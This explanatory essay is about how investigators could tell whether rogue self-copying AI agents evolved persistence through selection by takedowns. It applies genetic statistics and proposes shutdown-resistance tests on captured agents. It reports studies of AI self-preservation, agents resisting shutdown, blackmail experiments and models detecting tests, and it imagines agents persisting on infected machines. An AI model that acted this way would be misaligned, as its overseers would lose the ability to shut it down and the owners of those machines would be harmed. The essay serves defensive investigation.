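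A trait could spread among agents because its first carriers happened to be on a network with many easy targets. Finding the same trait on the rise in ten countries would add little evidence that the trait itself caused the spread if all ten populations descended from that original one.

The evidence for selection would be stronger if the trait had arisen separately in several lineages and become more common in each. Hodcroft and colleagues mention another mutation, S477N, which arose independently many times, and suggest that pressure from people's immune systems may be the reason. Repeated appearance would be weaker evidence for agents, because copies of one model tend to write similar things, so the same sentence could appear in ten lineages without selection. To count as evidence of selection, the sentence would have to become more common after it appeared, preferably only where defenders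 had been removing copies.

### A test that needs more than two dates

Geneticists have a test for whether a trait's share is changing in a consistent direction or just wandering. *Identifying Signatures of Selection in Genetic Time Series* (2013) introduced it as the frequency increment test. For each pair of successive samples, it rescales the change in the trait's share:

Y = (v₂ − v₁) / √(2 × v₁ × (1 − v₁) × (t₂ − t₁))

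Here v₁ and v₂ are the shares at times t₁ and t₂. Chance tends to change a share more when the trait is neither very rare nor very common and when more time has passed, and the denominator corrects for both effects. If only chance changes the shares, the values of Y should average zero, which a standard t-test can check.

Suppose a trait's share in six monthly samples is 20%, 27%, 36%, 44%, 55% and 62%. Chance alone would produce results this consistent about once in 5,000 tries. If the shares are instead 20%, 21%, 19%, 60%, 61% and 59%, chance alone would produce results at least as consistent about 40% of the time, so the test finds nothing unusual, even though one severe takedown would cause this kind of sudden jump. The test is therefore better suited to detecting the effects of routine removal over many months. It can't be used with only two samples, because they give a single value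 of Y.

How investigators group their samples by date can also change the test's result. *Challenges in detecting evolutionary forces in language change using diachronic corpora* (Karjus, Kirby and colleagues, 2018) applied the test to 36 English verbs with competing past tenses, such as "sneaked" and "snuck". Under most ways of grouping the years, three to seven verbs seemed to be under selection, but they weren't always the same verbs, and only four seemed to be under selection in most groupings.

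Passing the test also doesn't identify the cause. *Inferring processes of cultural transmission* (2017) makes the general point that when several processes predict similar patterns, rejecting chance does little to identify which one was responsible. For example, an operator who updated a tenth of the machines every month would also produce a steady rise.

### Evolutionary activity

Investigators may not know in advance which traits to examine. In *Measurement of Evolutionary Activity, Teleology, and Life*, Bedau and Packard (1992) proposed a way to identify adaptive ones. They argued that evidence of adaptation comes from new genes that organisms keep using. The appearance or survival of new genes is not enough, since useless genes can accumulate for a long time.

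In one simulation, organisms searched a grid for food, and each inherited a table listing what to do in every situation it could meet. Moving used energy. If organisms kept using a new entry in the table generation after generation, the entry was probably bringing in more energy from food than it used.

A later version of the method counts how many members of the population belong to each type and adds up the counts over time. Standish explains in *An Ecolab Perspective on the Bedau Evolutionary Statistics* that researchers subtract the part due to chance by running a neutral control, called a "neutral shadow", and counting only the activity in excess of it. For agents, investigators could count how many copies carried each inherited instruction each day. The shadow would be a simulated population with the same numbers of copies made and removed, but chance alone would decide which agents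 were copied and which were removed.

The method can also show whether adaptation continues. *A Classification of Long-Term Evolutionary Dynamics* (Bedau, Snyder and Packard, 1998) groups systems by whether their adaptive activity is absent, bounded or continually growing. According to Standish, the fossil record belonged to the last group, but none of the artificial systems measured at the time, including Tierra, did. A population of agents that adapted to one takedown and then stopped would be much less worrying than one whose adaptive activity kept growing.

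These statistics need near-complete records, which investigators of a real outbreak probably wouldn't have. A high score can also reflect size rather than adaptation. In *Flow-Lenia* (2025), a study of simulated lifelike patterns, some versions of the simulation showed more activity than others, but the ranking reversed after the researchers corrected for how much material each contained. And a useful feature would score highly whether it evolved or an operator wrote it.

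### From 20% to 60%

Suppose investigators collect 120 samples of an agent before a takedown and another 120 a few months after it. In the first set, 24 samples (20%) have a line in their memory files about resuming work after any interruption. In the second set, 72 (60%) have that line. Selection, an operator's update, biased sampling or chance could have caused the increase.

Sampling luck is the easiest explanation to dismiss. If the line's true share had stayed the same and each sample was an independent draw, the chance of a difference this large would be less than one in a billion. If each set had only ten samples, with the line appearing in two before and six after, the chance would be about 17%.

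It is harder to rule out that copies with the line survived by luck. If the takedown left only five random copies, there would be about a 6% chance that at least three of them had the line. Collecting thousands more samples afterward wouldn't help, because they would all descend from the same five copies. A family tree would help by showing how many lineages survived the takedown. If dozens did, and the line was more common across all of them, luck would be a poor explanation.

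Sampling can also be biased. Suppose the first set came mostly from a maker of TV boxes and the second mostly from a maker of routers:

| | TV boxes with the line | Routers with the line | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 10 of 100 (10%) | 14 of 20 (70%) | 24 of 120 (20%) |
| After | 2 of 20 (10%) | 70 of 100 (70%) | 72 of 120 (60%) |

Nothing has changed on either kind of device, which investigators could find out by comparing routers with routers and TV boxes with TV boxes before and after the takedown. If the samples were representative and the takedown really had cleaned more TV boxes than routers, the line would have become more common in the population, but still not because it helped any copy survive.

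To separate selection from an operator's update, investigators would need to follow the same machines through the takedown. Selection changes which copies are left, while an update changes the copies themselves. Suppose defenders had been watching 1,000 infected machines, 200 of which had the line, and that 100 still run the agent afterwards:

| | Survivors that already had the line | Survivors that did not | Of those, gained it later | Share with the line now |
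|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection | 60 of 200 | 40 of 800 | 0 | 60% |
| Operator's update | 20 of 200 | 80 of 800 | 40 | 60% |

In the first row, copies with the line survived six times as often as copies without it. In the second, both kinds survived equally often, and the operator added the line to half of the survivors that lacked it. In Price's equation, the selection term measures the first kind of change and the transmission term measures the second. Real data could easily show both kinds of change.

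An update would probably also put the same text into unrelated branches of the family tree within a short time, perhaps from one address and together with other changes. But agents could also gain the line by writing it themselves or copying it from one another. On Facebook, useful phrases moved between unrelated messages. Adamic and colleagues looked at 144 messages that had picked up a taunt of the form "most people won't copy this, but a few will". In 102 of them, the person who introduced the phrase, or one of that person's friends, had used it before. If agents had added the line themselves, the wording would probably vary more than in an update, and their logs might include their edits to the file.

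Even the first row doesn't prove that the line helped copies survive, because the copies carrying it might have shared some other advantage. Investigators could check by running the same clean-up on captured copies with and without the line, on identical isolated machines. Defenders who can't clean every region at once could also test this during the takedown by choosing the order at random. If the line helps copies survive, it should become more common in each region after that region's clean-up and stay level in regions not yet cleaned.

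### Testing a captured agent

Even if selection had spread the line about resuming work, the line might produce only a fixed behavior, not a drive to persist. The investigators could run a captured agent on an isolated copy of its machine and see how it responded to attempts to shut it down. They would also need to test the same model with the earliest known version of the agent's files, because some models resist shutdown without any selection. If the agent resisted in 10% of trials with the old files and 50% with the new ones, the inherited text would account for the difference. If it resisted equally often with both, the tendency probably came from the model.

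They could then reword the line and give the agent different jobs. If the tendency disappears when "interruption" is changed to "pause", the agent was responding to a particular word. A drive should remain after such changes and also appear in jobs that the agent's ancestors never did.

The agent might also be trying to finish its work. To test this, investigators could cancel the task or tell the agent that another program will take over. They should also threaten something other than the agent. In SurvAIval's cost-cut scenario, agents protected an ordinary tool at least as often as themselves. Zhang and colleagues report that none of the agents protecting the tool mentioned their own fate. An investigator who had threatened only the agent might have concluded that it wanted to survive.

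The hardest part would be testing whether the agent could find new ways to persist. The investigators would have to block every method described in its files and see whether it found another. They should repeat the test with several unrelated obstacles, because one success might come from a trick they had overlooked. The family tree would help here too, since it is the best guide to which obstacles the agent's ancestors had already met.

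An agent's explanation of its behaviour is useful but can't settle the question. Across the SurvAIval episodes with self-preservation, agents cited their own fate in 37%, the task in 30% and other people in 19%. These reasons fitted how behaviour changed between scenarios, but Zhang and colleagues caution that the reasons can't establish an agent's real motives. In simpler tests, *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) likewise counted a small model's choice to keep running as avoiding shutdown, but not as evidence that the model had a goal of surviving.

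All these tests could give the wrong result if the agent suspected it was being tested, as Claude Opus 4 did in some of the blackmail experiments. A captured agent might notice that its network had gone quiet or that the same request kept arriving. Investigators could vary how realistic the test environment was and see whether the agent's behaviour changed. They could also check logs from before its capture. Evidence there that it had worked around an unfamiliar obstacle on a real machine would be better than any test result.

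### Who wrote the instruction?

Suppose the agent passes every test and its files contain a sentence telling it to keep running by any means. The wording is a poor guide to whether a person wrote the sentence. In the token market run by Pilgrim and colleagues, a model that didn't know the payment rules wrote "Silence is mandatory", which reads like a deliberate order.

Investigators would have to trace the tendency back through the agents' family tree and run the same tests on the ancestors. If the earliest version already had it, it most likely came from the person who released the agent or the company that trained the model. If it appeared suddenly in many branches, they should look for an update or a change of model. The best evidence of evolution would be a series of small changes to the agents' files, each of which made the tendency a little stronger and spread after a takedown. The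 agents' own logs would also have to show where the changes came from.

Much of that evidence would be on machines that the takedowns had cleaned. Defenders who delete an agent without keeping a copy of its files and logs also delete the ancestors that later investigators would need. For example, samples from the computers that the FBI cleaned of PlugX would have been the best way to find out whether that worm had changed. However, saving an agent's memory files from someone else's machine may also mean saving the owner's private data.
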